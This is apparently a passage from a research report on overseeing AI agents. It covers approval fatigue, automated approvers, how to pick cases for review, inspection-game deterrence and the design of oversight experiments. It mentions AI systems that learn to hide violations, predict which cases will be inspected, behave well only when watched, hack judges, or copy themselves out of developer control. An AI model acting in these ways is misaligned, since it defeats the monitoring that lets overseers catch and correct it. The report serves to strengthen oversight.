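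Experience with a system may make users impatient as well as justifiably trusting. Before testing a new permission system in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of the 16 participants said they read permission requests carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" simply to make requests go away. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, also warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. A developer who treats past approvals as permission for future actions could therefore be assuming trust that the user never had.

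*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking, often to avoid hundreds of approval requests in a session. In 31, some of them among the 80, the request gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it can authorise any code in the script. Because the study covered reported incidents, it can't show how often either problem leads to harm.

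Even a rested reviewer would have trouble judging an uninformative request. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval requests in commercial agents show only the raw command on a single line. Showing which files a command would change could raise the detection rate without reducing how much people review.

### Taking work off the reviewer

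Anthropic's alternative to constant approval is a model that approves or blocks actions in the user's place. A fast filter first checks each action that the basic permission rules haven't already allowed, and it errs towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model examines it again with more careful reasoning. Anthropic measured the errors of both stages:

| Stage | Acceptable actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
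|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and careful check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The careful check removes most of the mistaken blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised the action. For instance, a user who asks the agent to tidy up proposed code changes hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

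At these rates, the automatic approver would stop about eight of the ten harmful actions in the 10,000-action example before they ran, and wrongly block about 40 acceptable ones. A mistaken block is usually a minor problem because the agent looks for another way to do the task. The agent turns to a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, so people handle far fewer cases.

The 17% figure comes from only 52 actions, with a rough 95% interval of 9% to 30%. It may also be too low, because the sample leaves out any actions that everybody overlooked. Anthropic collected the 52 from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards.

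In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the automatic approver blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers caught only six that it had allowed. Its performance didn't decline in longer sessions. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic approval. That comparison is weaker because users chose the mode themselves, perhaps according to the task.

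Together these results make a good case that an automatic approver is better than a person clicking through requests, but they don't show that it is better than a careful expert with time to investigate. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which automated permission systems missed some overreach when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous.

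Handing routine cases to a machine can also make people worse at the cases that remain. Mitchell and colleagues connect AI agents to an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more an automated system does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared they are when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues argue from earlier research and report no new measurements, so their paper doesn't show how quickly people who oversee AI agents lose these skills.

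Mitchell and colleagues recommend giving people breaks, rotating them between tasks, sharing long or high-stakes jobs among several reviewers, and having people regularly do the underlying work without AI. But even if fatigue caused the entire decline in Anthropic's experiment, rest could at best bring the testers back from 5% to 17%. Improving beyond that would require better information or more expertise.

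They also propose planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether the reviewer catches them. A reviewer who misses one could be given a break or retraining. This would measure a particular reviewer's decline instead of assuming a curve, but it uses up reviews. If five of the 50 cases a reviewer handles each day are planted, they take up a tenth of the reviewer's capacity. After 20 days there would be 100 planted cases, enough to estimate a detection rate near 50% to within about 10 percentage points.

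An organisation also needs more reviews when its reviewers are less reliable. *READY or Not* (2026), which tests policies for dividing work between AI agents and people, first assumed that human review succeeds 90% of the time. Lowering this to 80% raised the average share of cases needing review by 23 percentage points. At 80%, 311 of 496 policies met their reliability target only by sending every case to a person. If Turan is right about fatigue, the extra reviews would make reviewers even less reliable, and the organisation would then need more reviews again.

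## Which cases get the overseer's attention

Giving a tired reviewer fewer cases helps only if the cases left out are mostly safe to skip. The simplest targeting rule picks cases at random. Another picks the cases with the highest estimated risk of being bad. A third ranks cases by that risk multiplied by the harm each would do if it got through.

Suppose a monitor sets aside 300 of an AI agent's actions in a day, and a reviewer has time for 100:

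| Kind of action | Cases | Chance that each is harmful | Loss if harmful | Average loss per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oddly worded emails | 100 | 30% | $100 | $30 |
| Changes to customer records | 100 | 10% | $2,000 | $200 |
| Payments | 100 | 2% | $50,000 | $1,000 |

If the reviewer stops every harmful action they look at, the three rules give these average results:

| Rule | Harmful actions stopped | Loss prevented |
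|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 14 | $41,000 |
| Highest risk | 30 | $3,000 |
| Highest risk × harm | 2 | $100,000 |

Under the highest-risk rule, the overseer spends the whole day on emails. This stops more harmful actions than any other rule but prevents the least loss, even less than picking cases at random, so a manager who compared the rules by the number of errors caught would choose the worst one.

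Weighting by harm requires an estimate of the harm, which may be wrong. In this example, payments would still come first unless the estimate of their average loss was more than five times the true figure.

### Whether a review can change the outcome

A review also has to lead to a correction. If the reviewer could reverse only one bad payment in ten, reviewing a payment would prevent $100 of loss on average, and customer records should come first. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, combine these considerations in one score:

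review value = chance of error × ease of repair × impact / cost of review

The researchers tested ranking by risk alone against ranking by review value on 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims. They had planted errors in 360 of the answers. With time to review 144 answers, a reviewer would find about 142 wrong answers using the risk ranking and 144 using the review-value ranking. But the available evidence could directly correct only about 43 of the errors found using the risk ranking, compared with 102 using the review-value ranking.

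Because serious errors were often hard to repair, the second rule left 67% of errors unreviewed when weighted by severity, compared with 55% for ranking by risk alone. The researchers set the repair and impact values by hand and used no human reviewers. Raising the two ratings used to calculate the ease-of-repair value by 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, erased the rule's advantage.

An overseer can also save time by reviewing only part of a case. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) uses the example of an AI system that scores a scientific paper on novelty, soundness and clarity. A person then checks some of those scores, chosen to improve the final prediction as much as possible.

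### Selective review in practice

Meta uses risk scores to decide which changes to its software need a human reviewer. Adams, Banga and colleagues report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) that the number of changes per developer rose by 51% in a year, mostly because of AI agents, while the share that people reviewed within a day fell. Meta's automated system has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000 of them.

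One part of the system predicts which changes will cause an outage or similar incident. Adams and colleagues give an example of its intended use, in which it flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. A flagged change would then be 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, but the unflagged changes would still cause 40% of the incidents.

Changes that went through the automated system caused incidents one-fiftieth as often as other changes, and developers reversed them a third as often. The system selects low-risk changes, so these figures don't show that automated review is safer than human review.

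On public projects, whether a change gets reviewed seems to depend more on how much the contributor submits than on whether AI wrote it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* examined AI research code on GitHub. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of proposed changes that showed no trace of AI. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for changes with traces of AI, but this gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. For accounts that submitted very large numbers of changes, the review rate fell below 30%, though nobody had deliberately chosen to give these accounts less attention.

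*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes an experiment by Kale and colleagues on agents that misbehaved covertly. Sending people only the cases a monitor had flagged improved the detection rate by about 15% over having people oversee everything, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Jarmak cautions that the result comes from a test arena and may not hold for ordinary software review or at other false-alarm rates.

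### What random reviews reveal

An overseer who reviews only flagged cases never learns what the monitor misses. Suppose a monitor flags 100 of 10,000 actions. The overseer reviews all 100 and finds 10 harmful ones, then reviews a random 100 of the other 9,900 and finds one. Each action in that sample represents 99 unflagged actions, so the best estimate is that the monitor caught 10 harmful actions and missed 99. That is a detection rate of about 9%, whereas counting only the harmful actions the overseer found would give 10 of 11.

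That estimate is very uncertain because it rests on a single discovery. The number of missed actions could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 540. Jarmak gives a similar warning about a set of 1,000 cases with 20 defects. A random sample of 100 would contain about two defects, so missing one would change the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Sampling more heavily from the kinds of cases the monitor probably misses gives a better estimate for the same effort, provided the overseer reweights the results to match the real mix of cases.

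### When the system can predict the rule

A fixed ranking also means that some cases are never reviewed. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, one kind of planted error made a claim sound broader than the evidence allowed. In the one run they break down, the review-value rule ranked all of these errors below the cut-off. A system that learned from the reviews could make any number of these errors without consequence.

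Inspection games are mathematical models of this problem. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) defines them as games in which an inspector with limited resources checks whether someone is following rules that they have an incentive to break. Researchers have applied the models to arms control, tax audits and fare dodging.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects eight of an organisation's 20 controls each year and detects 80% of the faults in those eight. If the auditor chooses the eight at random each year, a given faulty control has a 32% chance of detection in one audit and a 69% chance over three. If the auditor inspects the same eight every year, the chance over three audits is 99% for those eight and zero for the other twelve, which an organisation that knew the list would neglect.

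### The deterrence condition

How much random inspection is enough to deter rule-breaking? Let q be the chance that the overseer inspects a case, D the detection rate, P the penalty and G the gain from breaking the rule. A rule-breaker pays P with probability qD. As in the enforcement equation, breaking the rule doesn't pay when the expected penalty exceeds the gain:

qDP > G

Suppose an agent does ten tasks, could gain 2 by cheating on any of them, and would lose 10 if caught. If an inspection detects cheating 80% of the time, each task needs more than a 25% chance of being inspected to deter cheating. Inspecting three tasks at random gives each a 30% chance, so the expected penalty for cheating on any task is 2.4, which exceeds the gain. But if the agent can predict which three tasks will be inspected, it can cheat on the other seven without being caught.

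The overseer should inspect tasks that offer a larger gain more often than others, without ignoring the rest. *Audit Games* (2013) studies this kind of choice in settings such as a hospital auditing who has opened patients' records. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) extends the model to several inspectors and describes their assignments as probabilities rather than a fixed list.

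A weaker overseer needs more inspections. If the detection rate in the ten-task example fell to 40%, the overseer would have to inspect more than half the tasks. Below 20%, even inspecting every task wouldn't deter cheating. False alarms make this worse because they also punish agents that obey. If F is the false-alarm rate, the condition becomes

q(D − F)P > G

D − F was about 0.2 for the participants in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment. If the penalty for cheating is five times the gain, such an overseer would have to inspect every case just to make cheating break even.

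Violations are also harder to deter when there are many cases. An overseer who can review 50 of 10,000 actions, chosen at random, has a 0.5% chance of inspecting any given action. Even if the overseer recognises every violation they see, the penalty needed to deter a violation is more than 200 times the gain from it.

Choosing cases at random is less useful when nothing adapts to how they are chosen. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) analyses a statistical problem in which people check some of an AI system's reports. The best plan is to check the reports where a human check would add the most information, and to choose at random only among those at the cut-off. When overseen agents may adapt, *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends combining random audits with audits triggered by warning signs, to stop agents from behaving well only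 when they expect scrutiny.

### Whether an AI system responds to penalties

The deterrence condition assumes that the agent compares gains with expected penalties. The economist Gary Becker analysed crime this way in 1968, and *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AI models. In that paper, a model has an incentive to do something if training makes it more likely to do it, whether or not the model reasons about rewards.

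Penalties can't deter a deployed model that doesn't learn between tasks and has no information about enforcement. A model that is still learning responds to the inspections used in its training, which may differ from those in use now.

Rare inspections may also work less well on a system in training than on a person who knows the rules. In the earlier example of a rare flaw, about one training batch in four contains the flaw. If the overseer inspects 0.5% of outputs, only about one batch in 780 contains an inspected example of it. The flaw could become much more common before the system received enough penalties to learn from, however large each penalty was.

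A more capable system may also respond to inspections by learning to hide violations, which lowers D, or to recognise which cases the overseer will inspect, which makes q zero for the cases where it breaks the rules. Inspections that deter nothing can still catch and stop harmful actions. If that is all they do, it is better to rank cases by expected harm and inspect the highest first.

### An auditor who stops looking

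The overseer's incentives also affect how much it audits. In the model by Agarwal and colleagues, an auditor is rewarded for catching bad work and penalised for every audit, with an additional penalty if the work was good. If the overseen system almost always behaves well, audits rarely catch anything and the auditor does better by stopping, but then the system can benefit from misbehaving again.

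Suppose the auditor gains 10 points for catching bad work, loses 1 point for each audit and loses 2 more if the audited work is good. When 75% of the work is good, auditing and not auditing are equally good for the auditor, because an audit gains 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 points on average and loses 1 + 0.75 × 2 = 2.5. If the system gains 2 points by misbehaving and loses 10 if caught, it does equally well by behaving or misbehaving when the auditor checks 20% of its work. This pair of rates is the only one at which neither side can gain by changing what it does.

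Doubling the penalty for getting caught to 20 would save the auditor effort by halving the audit rate to 10%, but the share of good work would stay at 75%. Reducing the effort each audit takes would raise that share, because the auditor would keep looking even when violations were rarer. An overseer could also deter violations by committing to a fixed audit rate above 20%, whatever the audits find.

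Agarwal and colleagues point out that learning systems may never settle at this balance, and propose adjusting the rewards during training. They tested this with two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model. One wrote a program or declined to, and the other tried to write a test that would expose a fault. With adjustable rewards, wrong programs fell from 61.9% to 28.6% of outputs, while with fixed rewards they stayed near 60%. They ran each method only once. On a separate set of 400 problems, the model trained with adjustable rewards gave fewer wrong answers than one trained with a simple fixed reward, but it solved fewer problems because it declined more often.

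This shows that the rewards changed the model's behaviour, but a full set of tests checked every program during training, so rare inspections might not have the same effect.

### Harm that depends on position

A faulty agent can do more harm when many other agents use its work, because its mistake can spread to them. Itkin's *Selective Control under Noisy Perception* examines whether an overseer should therefore concentrate on well-connected agents. This single-author paper reports a simulation with no AI models, and it reuses the 240 learning agents and six-community network from the delay study.

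Each agent produces one of three types of content. At the start, 35% of agents produce harmless content, 45% productive content and 20% dangerous content. An agent's type is separate from its choice to obey, bend or break the rules. The overseer can't see the types and relies on labels from an imperfect classifier.

About 12% of the agents are bridges, meaning that many of the shortest routes between other agents run through them. As in the delay study, the alarm level sets a basic chance of punishment. The overseer multiplies that chance by a number m for bridges labeled dangerous. When m is 1, the overseer treats all agents the same, and when m is 1.8, those bridges are 80% more likely to be punished.

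The paper judges the overseer by a "governance loss", which is the sum of three terms:

- Missed danger: the share of bridges that are dangerous but have another label, multiplied by the share that are both dangerous and breaking the rules.
- Wrongly suppressed good work: the share of bridges with a false dangerous label, multiplied by the share of all agents that the overseer punishes.
- Cost of control: the square of the average chance of punishment.

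### Why the loss rose and usefulness didn't

The first experiment compared four classifiers, with 50 runs for each. Usefulness is the average payoff to the agents, calculated from their true types.

| Classifier | Average usefulness | Bridges wrongly flagged | Dangerous bridges missed, as a share of all bridges | Governance loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 2.213 | 0% | 0% | 0.039 |
| Moderate errors | 2.212 | 7.7% | 5.0% | 0.056 |
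| Many false alarms | 2.216 | 22.8% | 5.1% | 0.088 |
| Many misses | 2.211 | 5.3% | 15.2% | 0.057 |

Usefulness stayed between 2.211 and 2.216, with no statistically significant differences, while governance loss more than doubled, from 0.039 to 0.088. Itkin concludes that an overseer who watched only average usefulness would see nothing wrong.

Much of this follows from how the measure was built. When false alarms are common, the classifier wrongly flags 20% of harmless agents and 35% of productive ones. Harmless agents make up 35% of the population and productive ones 45%, so the classifier wrongly flags 0.35 × 20% + 0.45 × 35%, or about 22.8%, of all agents, which matches the table. The overseer punishes about 20% of all agents, so the measure's second term is roughly 0.228 × 0.20 = 0.046. That is almost the whole rise of 0.049, and anyone could have calculated it before running the simulation.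 The paper acknowledges that the measure detects what it was designed to detect.

Usefulness also stayed flat for a simple reason. The paper describes an overseer that punishes whatever has a dangerous label, but its formula gives every agent the basic chance of punishment, and labels can change that chance only for bridges. The paper gives m in this experiment as 1.0 in one place and 1.35 in another. Labels would have no effect on punishment at 1.0, and at 1.35 false labels would raise the chance of punishment for fewer than 3% of agents. Either way, average usefulness could hardly have changed. The same explanation fits a later experiment, in which usefulness did not differ significantly between perfect labels and many false alarms, even when punishment was made up to 15 times as costly.

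An overseer could notice these errors from the classifier's ordinary false-alarm rate, without the new measure, because the classifier is equally likely to mislabel an agent anywhere in the network. The governance loss adds a breakdown into kinds of failure. But with equal weights, it barely changes when the classifier misses dangerous agents, because only about 5% of bridges were both dangerous and breaking the rules. A classifier that missed three-quarters of dangerous agents scored 0.057, practically the same as one with moderate errors.

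Loss was higher under false alarms for all 27 sets of weights that Itkin tried and at every value of m. It was also higher when an agent's behaviour could change its type. In that case, productive agents fell from 45% of the population to 32%, but the loss under many false alarms was 0.082, not significantly different from the 0.087 when types were fixed.

### Aiming at well-connected agents

Another experiment varied m on three kinds of network. It used the classifier with moderate errors and measured how many bridges were breaking the rules:

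| Network | Equal treatment (m = 1) | Strong targeting (m = 1.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Links placed at random | 29.6% | 25.9% |
| Six communities | 25.1% | 23.2% |
| A few heavily connected hubs | 33.4% | 33.6% |

The reductions on the first two networks were statistically significant, but the second result is weaker and the paper does not correct for its many tests. There was no detectable effect on the network with hubs. The networks are hard to compare because "bridge" means an agent with many connections in the random and hub networks, but an agent on many shortest routes in the six-community network.

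It is unclear whether strong targeting does more harm when labels are poor. With many false alarms, raising m from 1 to 1.8 increased the governance loss from 0.087 to 0.090, but with many misses, the strongest targeting gave the lowest loss. Neither difference was significant. The share of agents punished rose slightly in the six-community network, but this rise was not significant either.

Itkin also let the overseer choose m from six values between 1 and 2. Its reward fell when more bridges were wrongly flagged, and fell twice as much when more bridges were both dangerous and breaking the rules. The overseer's average choice settled near 1.5 regardless of the classifier's errors, even when a simulation with many false alarms ran four times as long.

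According to the paper, the reward explains why the overseer didn't weaken its targeting when false alarms were common. The number of wrongly flagged bridges depends on the classifier, so changing m can't affect it. The reward left out the extra punishment that stronger targeting brought to good agents, so stronger targeting could only appear to help.

It doesn't explain why the average stopped at 1.5, though. If the reward had clearly favoured stronger targeting, the overseer should have moved towards 2. Choosing at random among the six available values would also give an average of exactly 1.5. The reward may have varied so little between settings that the overseer learned almost nothing from it.

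### Does danger spread further from a bridge?

The governance loss is based on the assumption that errors at bridges matter more than errors elsewhere. Itkin tested this by placing the dangerous agents either on bridges or away from them. In the basic model, where agents influence only their immediate neighbours' rewards, position made no difference, and on average 21.8% of agents broke the rules in both cases. Increasing the number of links between communities tenfold didn't change the result.

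An agent's position mattered when dangerous content could pass from agent to agent. In this version, an agent could become dangerous when a large enough share of the agents influencing it were already dangerous. With that share set at 35%, danger that started on bridges peaked at 56.1% of the population, compared with 36.5% when it started on randomly chosen agents elsewhere. At 50%, the peaks were 33.9% and 24.1%. Where danger started made little difference when it spread very easily, because it then reached most of the population anyway.

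The number of connections explained the difference. When danger started on well-connected agents that weren't bridges, the peak was 55.5%, statistically indistinguishable from the 56.1% for bridges. Bridges in this network have 1.7 times as many connections as other agents, so being a bridge mostly indicates being well connected. Counting connections is also much easier than finding the shortest routes through a network.

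For AI agents, a comparable measure might be how many other agents use an agent's output, which an overseer could treat as a rough estimate of harm when ranking cases for review. The simulation supports this only by analogy, and only for problems that spread from agent to agent without quickly reaching everyone. The test also used 7.5 times as many links between communities as the main experiments, so it doesn't show whether position would matter in the sparser network where Itkin measured the governance loss.

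## Setting the limits as variables in an experiment

Some of Itkin's network results depended on settings that most of the runs held fixed, such as the number of links between communities. Experiments on oversight face the same problem. To find out which limit makes oversight fail, researchers have to change each limit separately and check that nothing else changed with it.

### Five variables

| Variable | How to set it | How to check the setting | What to measure | Main confound |
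|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | Keep one overseer and vary the overseen model, or the reverse | Both models' accuracy on the same tasks before any oversight | How often oversight fails at each gap | A stronger overseer may simply know more of the answers |
| Detection | Add errors to correct verdicts with a confusion matrix, or use a real weaker judge | Detection and false-alarm rates on labelled cases, before and after the run | Bad cases missed and acceptable cases flagged | Added errors are usually random, while a real judge's are often systematic |
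| Delay | Hold each verdict in a buffer for a set number of steps | Logged time from each action to the effective response | Harm done before the response, and the size of any swings | The overseer may use the wait to think or gather evidence |
| Capacity | Give the overseer a quota of reviews | Reviews completed, time spent on each, and age of the queue | Bad cases that nobody reviewed | Busy reviewers may judge less accurately |
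| Targeting | Fix the rule that picks cases for review | A random sample of the cases that the rule left out | Harm among reviewed and unreviewed cases | The overseen system may learn the rule |

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* measures the capability gap by accuracy before any exchange of arguments. It treats a judge weaker than both of its advisers as a stricter test than a judge weaker than only the better one. When a task has no single right answer, the gap can instead be measured with separate Elo ratings for each role, as in the games of Engels and colleagues.

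A confusion matrix gives the chance that a case of each true type receives each possible label. In the moderate-error condition of *Selective Control under Noisy Perception*, a dangerous agent has a 75% chance of being labeled "dangerous", a 20% chance of "productive" and a 5% chance of "harmless". If cases are only good or bad, the detection rate and the false-alarm rate determine the whole matrix.

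A buffer stores each observation or verdict and releases it a set number of steps later. The enforcement equation and the delay simulation come from Itkin's *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). In that simulation, the buffer starts out full of zeros, so the overseer sees no rule-breaking until the delay has passed and punishes almost nobody. A longer delay therefore extends this initial period, which is one reason to count only the second half of each run, as Itkin did. In a simplified version of the model, larger time steps made behaviour unstable at shorter delays.

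Experiments should measure the overseer's delay from the harmful action. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the mistake usually came early and the visible failure much later, so measuring from the first symptom would leave out most of the delay.

Review capacity is hard to change on its own. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that frequent or hurried approval requests can make reviews worse, so doubling the number of cases per hour may also lower detection. Researchers can keep the time per case constant and vary only the number of cases. They can also plant known errors at each caseload to see whether the reviewer's detection rate changes, a check that *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends alongside tracking queue age and approvals per hour.

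Experiments should measure detection separately from speed. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that spelled out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final accuracy hardly changed. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends measuring detection, the quality of interventions, time, mental workload and how well the system recovers, because the presence of an approval button is not evidence of any of these.

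### Ways to weaken an overseer

Experimenters usually have a capable model or person available and have to handicap it to create a gap. The choice of handicap affects which errors get through. Suppose an AI agent prepares a company's accounts and an overseer checks them:

- A smaller model may not understand how to account for leases. It will miss every mistake about leases, however long it looks.
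- A capable model with little computing time understands leases but may stop before finishing a long check. It will miss errors that take many steps to uncover.
- An overseer who can't see the invoices will miss a false total that fits everything else on the page. It can still catch a total that contradicts another figure.
- A person with ten minutes may never reach the last pages, or may approve whatever looks tidy. The misses depend on where an error sits and how it looks as much as on how hard it is to understand.

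The remedies differ as well. If the overseer lacks invoices, the agent or a rival model can quote them. If the overseer lacks time, a pointer to the suspicious page may be enough. Neither remedy helps much if the overseer has all the evidence but can't follow the argument.

In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) added another handicap by giving a calculator to some of the models making arguments but never to the judge. This handicap is easy to control, but it mostly causes arithmetic errors, and giving the judge a calculator would remove it.

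For research on systems more capable than their overseers, a smaller or older model is probably the best of these stand-ins because it lacks skill. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap more when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. A small model from the overseen model's own family may therefore miss errors because of shared origin as well as weakness. Using an overseer from another developer reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared two different kinds of AI judge and found that they made mistakes in the same places, even when the researchers used higher-tier models.

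### Random errors and real ones

Adding random errors to correct verdicts is easy and lets researchers set the exact detection rate, but it makes an overseer look better than a real judge with the same rate would be.

In *Selective Control under Noisy Perception*, the overseer draws a new label for every agent at every step. With moderate errors, it misses a dangerous agent 25% of the time, so the chance of missing the same agent ten times in a row is 0.25^10, or about one in a million. A real judge might instead miss a quarter of dangerous agents because it doesn't understand what they do. Its miss rate on a single look would also be 25%, but it would still miss that same quarter after ten looks.

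Adding more judges has the same problem. If k judges make errors with an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much independent evidence as

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

judges whose errors are unrelated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges, which makes the panel worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth about 3.5, and changing the model family, the style of prompt or the random seed used in training didn't eliminate the shared errors. A simulation that gave each judge its own random errors would miss all of this.

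Flipping labels at random can still show whether a conclusion survives ordinary noise. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a set of safety tests for language models, did this 1,000 times and found that the ranking of models stayed much the same. The paper notes that random flipping can't rule out systematic bias.

A better design compares a real weak judge with an overseer that errs at random. Researchers first measure the real judge's detection and false-alarm rates, then run the same experiment with random errors at those rates. Because the two overseers are equally accurate, any extra failures under the real judge come from the pattern of its errors.

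### A score that deference can't raise

An experiment also needs a measure on which an overseer can't score well just by trusting the system it oversees. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues illustrate this with a method they call OpenTrust, in which a model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the right answer to over 90% of a sample of grade-school mathematics problems, so the judge would also be over 90% accurate without any oversight.

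Their alternative is the agent score difference. The researchers run each question twice, once with the model arguing for the right answer and once with it arguing for the wrong one. If p(true) and p(false) are the probabilities that the judge gives to the model's answer in the two runs, then

agent score difference = log p(true) − log p(false)

A judge who believes the truthful model with probability 0.8 and the lying one with probability 0.6 gives a score of about 0.29. The two probabilities needn't add up to 1, because they come from separate conversations. OpenTrust scores zero because the judge believes the model completely in both conversations.

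Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used a version without logarithms in their experiments, to avoid infinite scores when a probability is zero. Their version simplifies to twice the difference between the two probabilities. If the judge can only accept or reject, p(true) is 1 minus the false-alarm rate F and p(false) is 1 minus the detection rate D, so the score is 2(D − F). The score therefore measures the same advantage for good work that determines whether training can improve a system despite random errors.

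The experiment used 100 mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3 making the arguments:

| What the judge heard | Score | Difference between the two probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.24 | 0.62 |
| One argument | 1.23 | 0.61 |
| A consultant it could question (four versions) | 0.28–0.37 | 0.14–0.18 |
| A debate (four versions) | 1.37–1.42 | 0.68–0.71 |

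The judge was much worse at separating truth from falsehood after questioning a consultant than when it heard nothing. Debate helped only modestly, because the judge could already solve most of these problems. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also found that the score rose with the debaters' persuasiveness. This is encouraging, but the trend is based on five combinations of model and tools.

The score is an average, so it could look good even if a few dangerous answers get through. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that later work examine the worst cases, since a single piece of vulnerable code might let an AI copy itself out of its developer's control. The score also depends on models that can argue convincingly for the wrong answer when told to, and on questions whose answers the researchers know.

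### Why to cross the limits

The simplest experiment changes one limit at a time and leaves the others at their defaults, but its result depends on those defaults. Doubling review capacity nearly doubled the harm stopped for the overseer who could read only 50 of 109 alerts, but made no difference for one who could already read them all. A researcher who started from the second overseer would conclude that capacity doesn't matter.

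Crossing the limits means testing every combination of their settings. This shows whether the effect of one limit depends on another, and every run helps estimate each limit's effect.

Crossing can also separate explanations that otherwise move together. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) asks how soon training teaches a model to win a judge's approval without becoming more accurate. The timing might depend on the gap between judge and model, or on the judge's own ability. Swapping in a better judge changes both. The paper measures the gap as

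logit(judge's AUC) − logit(model's accuracy), where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x))

The AUC is the chance that the judge scores a right answer above a wrong one. A larger gap between judge and model here means a greater advantage for the judge, the opposite of the capability gap used elsewhere in this report. A judge with an AUC of 90% and a model that solves 50% of problems have a gap of about 2.2, as do a judge with an AUC of 80% and a model that solves 31%. If the second model learns to fool its judge sooner, the size of the gap can't be the reason. However, the judges in the main experiments were at least as large as the models in training, so these pairs provide little evidence about judges that are weaker than the models they judge.

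### Delay and noisy labels in a simulation

In the fifth experiment of *Selective Control under Noisy Perception*, Itkin varied delay and classification errors together. He combined seven delays, from 0 to 14 steps, with the four classifiers described earlier and ran each combination 50 times, for a total of 1,400 runs. Itkin expected frequent false alarms to make the population unstable at shorter delays.

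The experiment found no interaction between delay and classifier errors, meaning that the effect of one did not depend on the other. With every classifier, about 6% of runs ended in runaway at delays of up to four steps, 16% at six and 30% at eight. The governance loss, the paper's combined penalty for missed danger, false alarms and control, depended on the classifier instead. It was about 0.043 with perfect labels and 0.092 with many false alarms, and the difference was roughly the same at every delay. The test for interaction gave p = 0.99 for the loss and p = 1.00 for runaway.

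If the runs under different classifiers had been independent, chance alone would normally have made the runaway rates differ somewhat more, giving a lower p-value. Itkin reused the same 50 random seeds for every classifier, so the near-identical rates suggest that the labels hardly changed what happened in each run.

The model's structure explains why. Delay acts on the overseer's alarm, which is an average of what the agents do and doesn't use the labels. The labels can change the chance of punishment only for the few well-connected agents, so they had almost no way to affect the swings. Delay mainly changes when enforcement rises and falls, and has much less effect on the long-run averages that make up the governance loss.

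In the eighth experiment, the overseer chose how strongly to target well-connected agents, at delays of 0, 6 and 14 steps and with either perfect labels or many false alarms. Over 300 runs, its average choice stayed near 1.5 in all six conditions, while runaway rose from 6% to 14% and then 34% as the delay grew. Itkin concludes that delay does not affect the targeting rule, but, as in the earlier targeting experiment, an overseer that had learned nothing would give the same average.

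The ninth experiment crossed six levels of label accuracy with six strengths of targeting and ran each combination 20 times. Moving from the worst labels to perfect ones cut the governance loss from about 0.089 to 0.040. Stronger targeting seemed to hurt slightly when labels were poor and help slightly when they were perfect, but the interaction was not significant (p = 0.73). The large effect of accuracy mostly follows from how the loss is defined, because perfect labels reduce its false-alarm term to zero.

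### When effects add and when they multiply

The limits had additive effects in Itkin's simulation but multiplicative effects in the earlier calculation of alerts detected, reviewed and answered in time. The results differ because the two models are structured differently and measure different things.

A harmful action in the first calculation has to pass through every step before the overseer can stop it, so a failure at any step makes success at the others useless. Suppose an overseer reviews every alert, and take two detection rates and two speeds of response:

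| | 80% of responses in time | 40% of responses in time |
|---|---|---|
| Detects 90% | Stops 72% | Stops 36% |
| Detects 45% | Stops 36% | Stops 18% |

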